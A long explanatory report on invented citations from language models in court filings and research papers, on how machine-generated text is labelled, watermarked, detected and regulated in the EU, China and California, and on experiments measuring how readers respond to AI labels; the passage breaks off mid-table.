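Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing cases that a language model made up. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about such filings. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an early total of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company.

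The database can't show what share of filings contain invented cases, because it doesn't count filings without them. Use of AI has also grown. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a study of 1,600 randomly chosen court documents, in which the share flagged by an AI-writing detector rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. If, for example, AI-assisted filings rose from 1,000 to 18,000 and those containing invented cases rose from 100 to 900, the count of filings with invented cases would be nine times as high, even though their share of AI-assisted filings had fallen from 10% to 5%.

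The count also depends on how carefully people check citations. An invented case that nobody looks up never reaches the database, so the total could rise if judges became more suspicious, even with no increase in errors. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

Tests of legal research tools also don't measure how often machine-written text already in use contains errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools that search real legal documents hallucinated 17–33% of the time. The study tested the tools' answers before a lawyer had checked them, and a filing may contain none of those errors or several.

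### How invented cases got into a Georgia court order

In a dispute between a husband and wife in Georgia, a trial court issued an order that relied on cases that don't exist. At least one lawyer and the judge should have caught this, because lawyers must confirm that the cases they cite are real and judges are responsible for the orders they sign. The wife, who had been trying to have an earlier order voided, appealed.

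The problem came to light on appeal. The husband's side had filed a brief that repeatedly cited nonexistent cases, according to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The appeals judge, Watkins, wrote that the court could "only speculate" that AI had prepared the brief. The judge sent the case back to the lower court, partly because the fake cases made it impossible to review the wife's petition properly.

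Nobody had established that a model wrote the brief. The same uncertainty affects any count of such cases, because the total depends on whether it includes those where AI use is likely but unproven.

### Estimating a rate for research papers

Research papers are easier to audit because they list their references in a fairly standard form, and large databases record most published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They couldn't treat every missing title as invented, because databases have gaps and programs sometimes misread references. They therefore used the share of missing titles before language models became common as a baseline:

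```
invented share = missing share now − missing share before
```

This subtraction is the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the earlier share used as the false-alarm rate. By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, were invented. The estimate was 0.21% for the biology site bioRxiv, 1.91% for SSRN, which covers social science and law, and 0.27% for PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections for all of 2025.

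The method assumes the false-alarm rate stayed the same. If authors had started citing more work that databases don't list, the estimate would be too high. But missing references were more common in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, which supports the researchers' explanation. The estimate could also be too low, because an invented reference with a real paper's title would pass the check.

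An audit published in *The Lancet* found far fewer invented references than Zhao did. It found a fabricated reference in one biomedical paper in 458 in 2025, and in one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, where papers average about 51 references, there would be one invented reference for every seven papers. Different definitions explain at least part of this gap. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identification number, so it would miss invented references without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the number led to a different work and the title couldn't be found.

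Neither study shows that a model invented any particular reference, and automatic checkers aren't accurate enough to settle individual cases. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other serious faults. RefChecker had the highest detection rate, catching 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. At those rates, if 0.39% of references were invented, fewer than one in 100 flagged references would be invented.

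Checking by hand identifies cases more reliably but usually covers fewer texts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, and treats this as a minimum because it counted only clear cases. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

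Reviewers often miss invented references. Zhao's team estimates that 78.8% of invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The team also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with invented references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of those references remained. At ACL 2026, a leading language-technology conference, final checks found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted. The organisers then issued a statement on rejecting such papers.

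### How quickly the figures age

Some of these faults come from the product or from the people using it, so a laboratory test of the model alone would miss them. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Suzgun and Zou think this difference probably comes more from the BBC's restrictions on AI companies than from how well the chatbots search. A change in those restrictions could alter the answers without any change to the model.

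Products change faster than people can audit them. The EBU audit tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, but by the time the report came out in October 2025, the free version had moved to GPT-5. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was interested in continuing the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, more than a year after the assistants gave those answers. The BBC's results had improved by 14 points in about six months, so the 45% figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

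Automatic audits are easier to repeat, but they usually apply a narrower standard. Suzgun and Zou could score answers to new questions every day because each question had one correct option, whereas the EBU needed journalists to judge whether an answer lacked context or presented opinion as fact.

Audits of published text remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced. Newer models may invent fewer references, but the invented ones already in journals will stay there until someone finds and corrects them.

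## What a machine-generated label says and how it is attached

People who audit court filings and research papers often can't tell whether a model wrote the errors they find. A label added at the start could settle that, but people use labels to mean several different things.

### Four statements a label can make

A company could put any of these labels on the description of its clean-up program:

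| Label | What a reader learns | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Written by an AI model" | Where the wording came from | How often that model is wrong, and whether anyone checked |
| "Written with AI help" | A model did something, from fixing commas to drafting nearly all of it | How much it did, and in which sentences |
| "Reviewed by an engineer" | Someone takes responsibility for having looked | Whether the engineer ran the program or only read the description |
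| "The sentence about the missing folder is false" | Which claim to reject | Whether the other five claims are right |

"Machine-generated" covers only the first of these. Suppose one model gets 2% of its claims wrong and another gets 20% wrong, and an engineer reviews half of each model's descriptions and corrects 80% of the errors in that half. The four groups then have error rates of 0.4%, 2%, 4% and 20%. The label would be accurate for all four, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell how much to discount the claims.

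According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the European Union's voluntary code on labelling required publishers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final version dropped this. It offers three free icons instead, marked "AI generated", "AI modified" and just "AI". In user tests, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. The extra word is optional, though, so a publisher can use the plain "AI" icon whether a model rewrote one paragraph of an article or wrote all of it.

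### How labels get lost

The simplest label is a *visible notice*, such as a sentence or icon near the headline. It needs no special software, but anyone who copies a paragraph from the middle of the page will not copy the notice with it.

*Signed metadata* is information stored in a file alongside its contents, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. It can record which system produced the text and when. A PDF or a Word document can carry metadata, but text pasted into a message can't. ChannelNews' *AI Act* lists export, conversion, screenshots and republication as ways the metadata can be lost, so a file without it may still be machine-written.

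A *statistical watermark* is a hidden pattern in the choice of words, so it remains when the text is copied. Rewriting and translation weaken or remove it. Massin (2026) explains in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google develops a watermark called SynthID and also supports the C2PA metadata standard. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make the writing worse.

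If a text has no mark, *detection software* can still estimate from its style whether a model wrote it. The software works without help from the model's developer, but it can be wrong because editing changes the style and some people write like a model.

### A worked watermark

A model usually has several suitable words to choose from. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that a watermarking program uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. In a simple version, the key marks half of all words as favoured at each step. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words in a text. Without the watermark, about half the words should be favoured by chance.

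Suppose 130 words in a 200-word text are favoured. Chance would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1:

```
score = (favoured words − n/2) / √(n/4)
      = (130 − 100) / √50
      = about 4.2 standard deviations above chance
```

Only about one in 75,000 texts without the watermark would reach 130, so this score is strong evidence that the wording came from a system using that key. It falls short of proof because about 13 in a million human-written texts of this length would also score this high. The calculation also treats words as independent, but a text that repeats the same phrases can score high by accident.

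The score depends heavily on length and editing, even if the model always favours words equally strongly:

| Text | Favoured words | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 26 | 1.9 |
| 200 words | 130 | 4.2 |
| 800 words | 520 | 8.5 |
| 200 words, after someone replaces 20 | 127 on average | 3.8 |
| 200 words, after someone replaces 100 | 115 on average | 2.1 |

About one unmarked text in 50 would score 115 or more, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone. Infostart reports that even slight rewriting removes the pattern completely. In this simple version, light editing only weakens it, but translation replaces every word. We would also expect a low score if the text came from a person, a model without a watermark, or another company's model with a different key.

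The watermark score does not measure whether the text is true. If an engineer corrected the false sentence about the missing folder, the description would keep nearly the same score. A model also has little choice in how it words names, dates and numbers, so they carry little of the watermark, although they are often what a reader most needs to check. The score also does not show whether the model invented the facts or a person supplied them for the model to write up.

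The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires watermarks on plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but acknowledges that these may be less reliable than watermarks on very long text. Because a detector could give misleading results, companies may restrict it to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and regulators. Ordinary readers may therefore have no way to check a suspicious text for a watermark.

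### Detecting text that has no mark

Bontcheva and colleagues judged that detectors for unmarked content were not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the law's quality requirements. Error rates vary widely between detectors. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas compared four detectors in 2025. The best commercial one, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on short passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing.

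Even rare false alarms matter when few texts are machine-written. If the detector in the study of court documents wrongly flagged 0.5% of human writing, false alarms could account for about half of the 1% it flagged in 2023 but very little of the 18% it flagged in 2026. The rise would still be good evidence of growing AI use, but a flag on a single filing from 2023 would be weak evidence that AI wrote it.

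### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video it generates, and to provide a way to detect those marks. Organisations that publish this output must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text qualifies for an exception.

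Both duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave suppliers four more months to mark the output of systems already on the market. This extension ended on 2 December, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Publishers got no extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

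Following the code is one way to show compliance. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies that sign the section on marking also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that readers won't have to try each company's detector.

Much of the text that people most need to check falls outside these rules. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code from marking and may also exclude comments that form part of it. They also exclude some technical documents that stay inside a company and messages that only other machines will process, such as one agent's report to another. Grammar corrections and translations need no mark, but summaries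 do. The clean-up program's description might count as internal technical documentation and so carry no mark.

The duty to add a visible label is narrower still, because it covers only published text. A news summary that a chatbot gives to the person who asked for it doesn't count as published, so the answers in the EBU audit wouldn't have needed one. The chatbot's supplier must still make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

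### The exception for reviewed text

A publisher can leave the visible label off public-interest text if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find.

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. It must include fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review and a quick approval don't count. The guidelines' examples and rules lead to these results:

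| Public-interest text | Visible label needed? |
|---|---|
| A newspaper's AI summary of an article, controlled by the editor-in-chief | No |
| A public safety warning written by AI and approved by an official of the responsible agency | No |
| A weather service's AI-written storm warning, posted without review | Yes |
| AI articles revised by another AI system, then checked by a person for grammar only | Yes |
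| A reviewed article that an AI system substantially rewrites after the editor's approval | Yes |

The fourth case is a useful precaution because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. The last case prevents a publisher from relying on a check of words that readers will never see.

A good argument for the exception is that a newspaper already answers for errors in its articles, whoever drafted them, and a label on a carefully checked article could make readers distrust it for no reason. But the exception also makes a missing label harder to interpret. Readers can't tell whether a person wrote an unlabelled article on a public issue, a model wrote it and an editor checked it, it predates August 2026, or the publisher broke the law.

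It is also hard to confirm afterwards that a review took place. Under the code, publishers without established editorial procedures must describe their process and staffing, but they don't have to document each review. A regulator could find a sensible policy and enough editors but no record of whether anyone checked a particular article. The guidelines also don't set a minimum share of errors that fact-checking must catch.

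### Labelling rules in China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put visible notices on generated text and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark content as *AI-generated* if the metadata confirms it, *possibly generated* if only the user has declared it, and *suspected* if the platform has only found signs of it, so readers can tell how strong the evidence is. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible notice, but the service must first explain the user's labelling duties and must keep a record for at least six months.

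California's AI Transparency Act, its general law on AI labels, covers images, video and audio but not text. The legislature delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. For text, the state has rules for particular uses. Under AB 3030, in force since 2025, clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The notice is not required if a licensed or certified health worker has read the message, and the EU has a similar exception for reviewed text.

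| Rule | Text covered | What it requires | Does human review remove the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, suppliers | Most generated text | Machine-readable mark | No |
| EU, publishers | Published text on public issues | Visible label | Yes, with editorial responsibility |
| China | Text from public AI services | Visible notice, plus metadata in files | No |
| California, AB 3030 | Messages about patients' health | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Yes, by a licensed or certified health worker |
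| California, SB 524 | Police reports | Disclosure, signature and retained first draft | No, because review is compulsory |

### Police reports in California

Some police officers use AI systems that draft reports from body-camera recordings. Since 1 January 2026, SB 524 has required such reports by California police to disclose that AI wrote all or part of them and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the system and which recordings it worked from.

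Suppose a draft states that a suspect "reached for a knife", and the signed report states that he "reached into his pocket". A defence lawyer would learn from the disclosure that AI was used, but not that the wording had changed. Comparing the report with the draft would show the change, and the recording might show which version is right. If the officer had kept the draft's wording, the signature would make it harder to blame the software.

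The combination still can't prove that the officer read the draft carefully. An officer whose report is identical to the draft could have checked every sentence and found no mistakes, or signed without reading. The Georgia court order that relied on invented cases also had a judge's name on it. But California's rules, unlike a label alone, preserve the evidence someone would need to find such an error later.

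### How Wikipedia handles suspected AI text

Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite article text, so it has no general label for acceptable machine-written articles. There are two main exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help with translations, under separate rules.

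Editors who suspect that someone has broken the rule can put a notice at the top of the article. They use it to warn that the text may come from a language model and may contain invented claims or references, and to ask editors to remove such material. Unlike an ordinary provenance label, the notice is also a request for checking, so editors can remove it once they have dealt with the problems.

Administrators can delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it contains clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist. Volunteers also maintain a long list of stylistic habits common in AI writing, but under the rules, style alone isn't enough to justify penalising an editor. This distinction is sensible because an invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, while a stock phrase is only weak evidence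 that a model wrote the text.

### The case for and against labels

Labels can give readers information that they can't get from the text. Knowing that a model wrote it can help readers decide which errors to look for, such as invented references. A label can also identify someone to hold responsible. Reliable labels on court filings would let researchers count how many were machine-written, a total that Charlotin's database lacks.

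One objection is that the labels are too vague to act on, since "AI" on an article can cover anything from a rewritten paragraph to a text nobody has read. More labels won't necessarily help. Meta, which signed the code, warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land.

Evasion is a more serious problem, because the people most willing to mislead readers are also the least likely to label their text. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 articles are machine-written. Careful publishers label 100 of them, and careless or dishonest publishers leave the other 300 unlabelled. In those 300, 20% of claims are wrong, compared with 5% in the labelled articles and in the 600 written by people. If all the articles make the same number of claims, 10% of the claims in the 900 unlabelled articles are wrong, twice the rate in the labelled ones. A reader who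 trusted unlabelled articles more would favour the less accurate group, even though every label was correct.

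## Experiments on how readers judge labelled text

An accurate label can still do harm, for example if it leads readers to disbelieve a carefully checked article. To measure how readers respond to labels, researchers show people the same texts and decide at random who sees them with a label. Comparing labelled and unlabelled articles online wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because the two groups also differ in subject, publisher and accuracy.

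### Why an experiment needs both true and false text

Suppose readers rate how likely some claims are to be true, from 0 to 100. Half the claims are true, and each one carries a label for half of the readers:

| | Without the label | With the label | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| False claims | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Discernment | 30 | 28 | 2 |

The discount, or average fall in belief, is 5 points. Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims, shrinks from 30 points to 28:

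```
change in discernment = fall for false claims − fall for true claims
                      = 4 − 6 = −2
```

The label would have looked helpful if the experiment had used only false claims, which readers believed 4 points less when they were labelled, and harmful if it had used only true ones. An experiment that uses only one kind of claim can measure how much a label lowers belief in that kind, but not whether it helps readers tell true claims from false ones.

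### Headlines labelled as AI-generated

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people. The first took place in the United States in 2023 and used 16 news stories, half of them true. Each story had two headlines, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the article, and each participant saw one of the two. One group saw no labels. Another saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every headline that ChatGPT wrote. Half of the participants rated accuracy, from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true), and the rest rated how likely they would be to share the headline.

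The label lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, or about 4% of the scale's range. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label had no clear effect on discernment. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since the margin of error on the 0.21 was about 0.12. A third group saw the label on some human-written headlines, and the ratings of those headlines fell by about as much as ChatGPT's.

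The discount is small compared with the effect of the headlines' content. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, a gap about six times the size of the discount. Another group saw the false headlines labelled "False", which lowered those headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.58 points.

Another result makes the discount look less unfair. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the original headlines for the same stories, so the label roughly cancelled an advantage that came from the wording alone. The match may be a coincidence, though, and the headlines that people wrote had no such advantage to cancel.

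### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in March 2024, tested why the label lowers belief. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated how accurate ten headlines were and how willing they were to share them. Some saw the label without an explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated".

| Definition | Effect of the label on ratings |
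|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved the wording | Not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The unexplained label had almost the same effect as the definition with the most AI involvement. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. Participants' own answers mostly support this. On a seven-point scale of agreement, they tended to agree that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (5.11) but tended to disagree that it means AI also chose the topic (3.29), so they may assume a person did.

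If so, an article marked with the EU's plain "AI" icon could lose a newspaper as much trust when a model only tidied the sentences as when it wrote everything. More specific wording seems to help. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, readers in another study found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted".

The timing of disclosure may also matter. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 people. An AI byline at the start had no significant effect on credibility, whether it named AI alone or AI with a person. Credibility fell when readers learned about concealed AI use only after reading. Those readers also had reason to feel deceived, so the fall doesn't measure distrust of AI alone.

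### A sample that represents the public

Most of these experiments use participants from online panels that anyone can join, whose members may be unusually familiar with AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

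The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, again about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

Half of the participants had first read a short introduction to generative AI, which explained that news organisations had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected this to increase the discount, but their figures imply that it fell from roughly 0.24 points without the introduction to 0.08 with it. The introduction may have made AI-written news seem normal. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the discount, the discount may be smaller now that far more people use these systems.

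This is the best evidence here on how large the discount was in a whole population, but it covers only one article. There was no false version for comparison, so it can't show whether the label affected readers' ability to tell true from false.

### Labels on misleading images

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared several label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

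| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First experiment: AI-generated | −0.14 |
| First experiment: false | −0.23 |
| First experiment: manipulated | −0.27 |
| Second experiment: AI-generated and could mislead people | −0.34 |

Every label lowered belief, and warnings about deception tended to lower it more than labels that only stated the origin. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

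Because every post was misleading, any fall in belief counted as an improvement, and a label that made people distrust all images equally would have scored just as well. The results are also about pictures, where knowing that a machine produced the image can settle whether the event in it happened. Machine authorship is much weaker evidence about whether a sentence is true.

### When readers don't notice the label

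A label can fail because people overlook it. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a University of Warwick working paper, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read a real article from the news site The Conversation. The article came with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image, and with or without a line stating the source. They then offered the readers the site's weekly newsletter.

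Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group asked for the newsletter, and the differences could be due to chance. But readers had barely noticed the label. Of those who saw the AI image with its label, 51.6% later said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it without one. Even 47.2% of people who saw the real photograph with no credit thought it was AI-generated.

Adena and colleagues also split participants by whether they had identified the image's origin correctly. The AI image reduced demand for the newsletter by about 10 percentage points among those who were right and raised it by about as much among those who were wrong. They interpret this as a penalty that appears only when readers recognise AI.

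The split doesn't support that conclusion. Readers who were right about the photograph thought it was real, and those who were right about the AI image thought it was fake, so comparing the two groups compares trusting readers with suspicious ones. The suspicious readers wanted the newsletter less whichever image they had seen. All the readers also judged the image after deciding about the newsletter, so a low opinion of the site could have made them suspect the image.

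Comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned gives some evidence of a penalty. On average, people who saw the labelled AI image rated the site's quality lower than people who saw the credited photograph. At least one participant thought the line under the image meant that AI had also written the article, which shows that readers can apply a label on one part of a page to the rest.

### Labels and persuasion

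*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. The researchers had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors by hand. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. The message was introduced as information from "an expert AI model", from "a policy expert", or with no stated source. Nearly all the readers noticed the label.

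Among participants who saw either of the two labels, 92.0% believed it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average across the whole experiment, and the label made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Based on the intervals, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by up to about 1.7 points (18% of the average change) compared with no label, but a larger reduction is unlikely. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the message to be.

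The researchers had removed the errors from the messages, which were therefore largely accurate as well as persuasive. Readers who lowered their belief would have been making a mistake, so the result doesn't show that readers failed to protect themselves. The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI. Among participants who saw no label, 31% already thought that AI had written the message, so a label would not have surprised them.

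In an experiment about trickle-down economics, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that misleading text influenced people whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. This may depend on the topic, according to the paper's discussion.

These results are compatible with the British experiment, where the label lowered perceived accuracy but not support for the policy. A reader can think an article slightly less reliable and still find its argument convincing. It doesn't matter much who makes an argument for paying student athletes, but a claim about how many colleges already pay them depends on the writer getting the number right.

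### A label that raised belief in false posts

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had GPT-4 turn articles from a Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours into social media posts about food safety and disease. Four posts gave the correct science and four repeated the rumours. In 2024, 433 people in China read all eight and rated each from 1 (not at all reliable) to 5 (extremely reliable). The survey software randomly selected which posts carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

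The notice lowered the ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised those of false posts. The size of the rise depends on how one reads the published coefficients. If the −0.922 reported for false posts is the interaction term, as seems likely, the notice raised their ratings by about 0.71 points. In that case, discernment fell by 0.92 points on a scale with a range of four, and average belief rose.

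The notice's position was random and each person saw all the posts, so differences between posts or between readers are unlikely to have produced this result. The explanation for it is much less certain. Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false but factual-sounding posts more believable, and also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes true posts less believable. But they didn't measure whether participants held either view. It would also be odd for a red warning beginning "Attention" to reassure people about a post's objectivity.

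The attitudes they did measure give mixed support. As one would expect, people with more negative views of AI lowered their ratings of true posts more. They also raised their ratings of false posts less, but only for one of the two topics.

A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their first impression. Before the experiment, the researchers kept only true posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Anything that made readers less certain would therefore lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false posts. If the unlabelled averages were 4 for true posts and 2 for false ones, the reported changes would take them to about 3.8 and 2.7, almost halfway towards 3.5. Because 3.5 is a little above the middle of the scale, uncertainty may not fully explain the changes.

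The readers in this experiment lost accuracy by giving up their first impressions, which were good. Such a shift could be reasonable if machine-written text sounds equally convincing whether or not it is true. A reader should then rely less on how a post sounds and more on how often such posts are right.

A study could test the two explanations against each other by adding true posts that sound absurd and false posts that sound sensible. If the notice mainly creates uncertainty, it should raise belief in the absurd-sounding true posts and lower belief in the sensible-sounding false posts. If it instead makes factual-sounding falsehoods seem objective, it should raise belief in the sensible-sounding false posts.

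### Has anyone repeated the result?

The closest comparison is Li and Yang's (2024) *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, an experiment from the same period that was also about health and used the same Chinese recruitment platform. Each of the 800 participants saw two accurate and two inaccurate texts. Half saw the label "Content generated by AI" on every text, and the other half saw no labels.

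Averaged over news and advertisements, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of true texts by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale and raised that of false texts by 0.01. The directions match Lin and Zhang's result, but changes this small could easily be chance. The label had a clearer effect on sharing, making people 0.18 points less willing to share true texts and 0.10 points more willing to share false ones. This shrank the gap between the two by about a fifth, and this narrowing was statistically significant.

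Li and Yang's experiment isn't a direct replication. Its label was a plain statement in a corner of the text, and each participant saw only labelled or only unlabelled texts. Assignment wasn't strictly random either, because the labelled group was recruited first. Still, if labels usually raised belief in false health claims by most of a point, the experiment should have found a difference of more than 0.01. Altay and Gilardi's larger experiments, which also used true and false items, found that belief fell by a similar amount for both. For now, the reversed effect is best treated as a real possibility under particular conditions, such as when a prominent warning appears on only some posts.

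### How labels affect the text without them

If some articles carry a warning, readers may conclude that the others are safe to believe. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*. Earlier research found it with fact-checkers' warnings. According to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persisted even when researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

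Evidence of the effect is weaker for AI labels on text. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines in either experiment. In the second, they estimated a rise of 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The label lowered ratings of labelled headlines by only about 0.10 points in that experiment, so the result can't rule out an equally large rise for unlabelled ones.

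*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) did find a spillover with images, in an experiment with 1,354 people. When AI images were labelled, participants were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims shown with the labelled AI images. Both errors come from treating an image's origin as evidence about the claim beside it.

The surrounding text can also change how much an AI label lowers readers' judgements of a text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of both. Altay and Gilardi describe a similar pattern in headlines studied by Longoni and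 colleagues. An AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points among people who saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points among people who saw both AI and human labels.

People ordinarily read a mixture of labelled and unlabelled text, so experiments that show each person a single labelled article may understate how much readers mark down labelled text. But the mixture is far more noticeable in an experiment than over a day's browsing.

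Readers would be right to trust unlabelled articles more if machine-written articles were less accurate and all of them were labelled. But if careless publishers leave the label off, as in the earlier example, readers may put that extra trust in machine-written text.

### Results across many experiments

Three reviews have combined results from larger groups of experiments:

- Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility.
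- Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found a small penalty for news labelled as AI-written instead of human-written.
- A report by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) covers 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation, with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes its main result on labels as a modest average fall in credibility that varies widely with the design and the medium.

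The second review also found that the AI label carried a larger penalty when a person had written the text. Many experiments put an AI label on human writing to keep the words identical, so their average may overstate the penalty when publishers correctly label machine-written text. But Altay and Gilardi tested headlines written by people and by machines and found little difference, so this may depend on the material.

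The IPIE report advises against relying on labels alone. It found that giving people correct information before they encountered the misinformation worked most consistently. This is much harder to do, because someone has to know in advance which false claim is coming.

### Is the discount the right size?

The experiments that measured belief in text give these results, with each change expressed as a share of the distance between the ends of the scale:

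| Experiment | People | Included true and false text? | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first | 1,976 | Yes | −4% |
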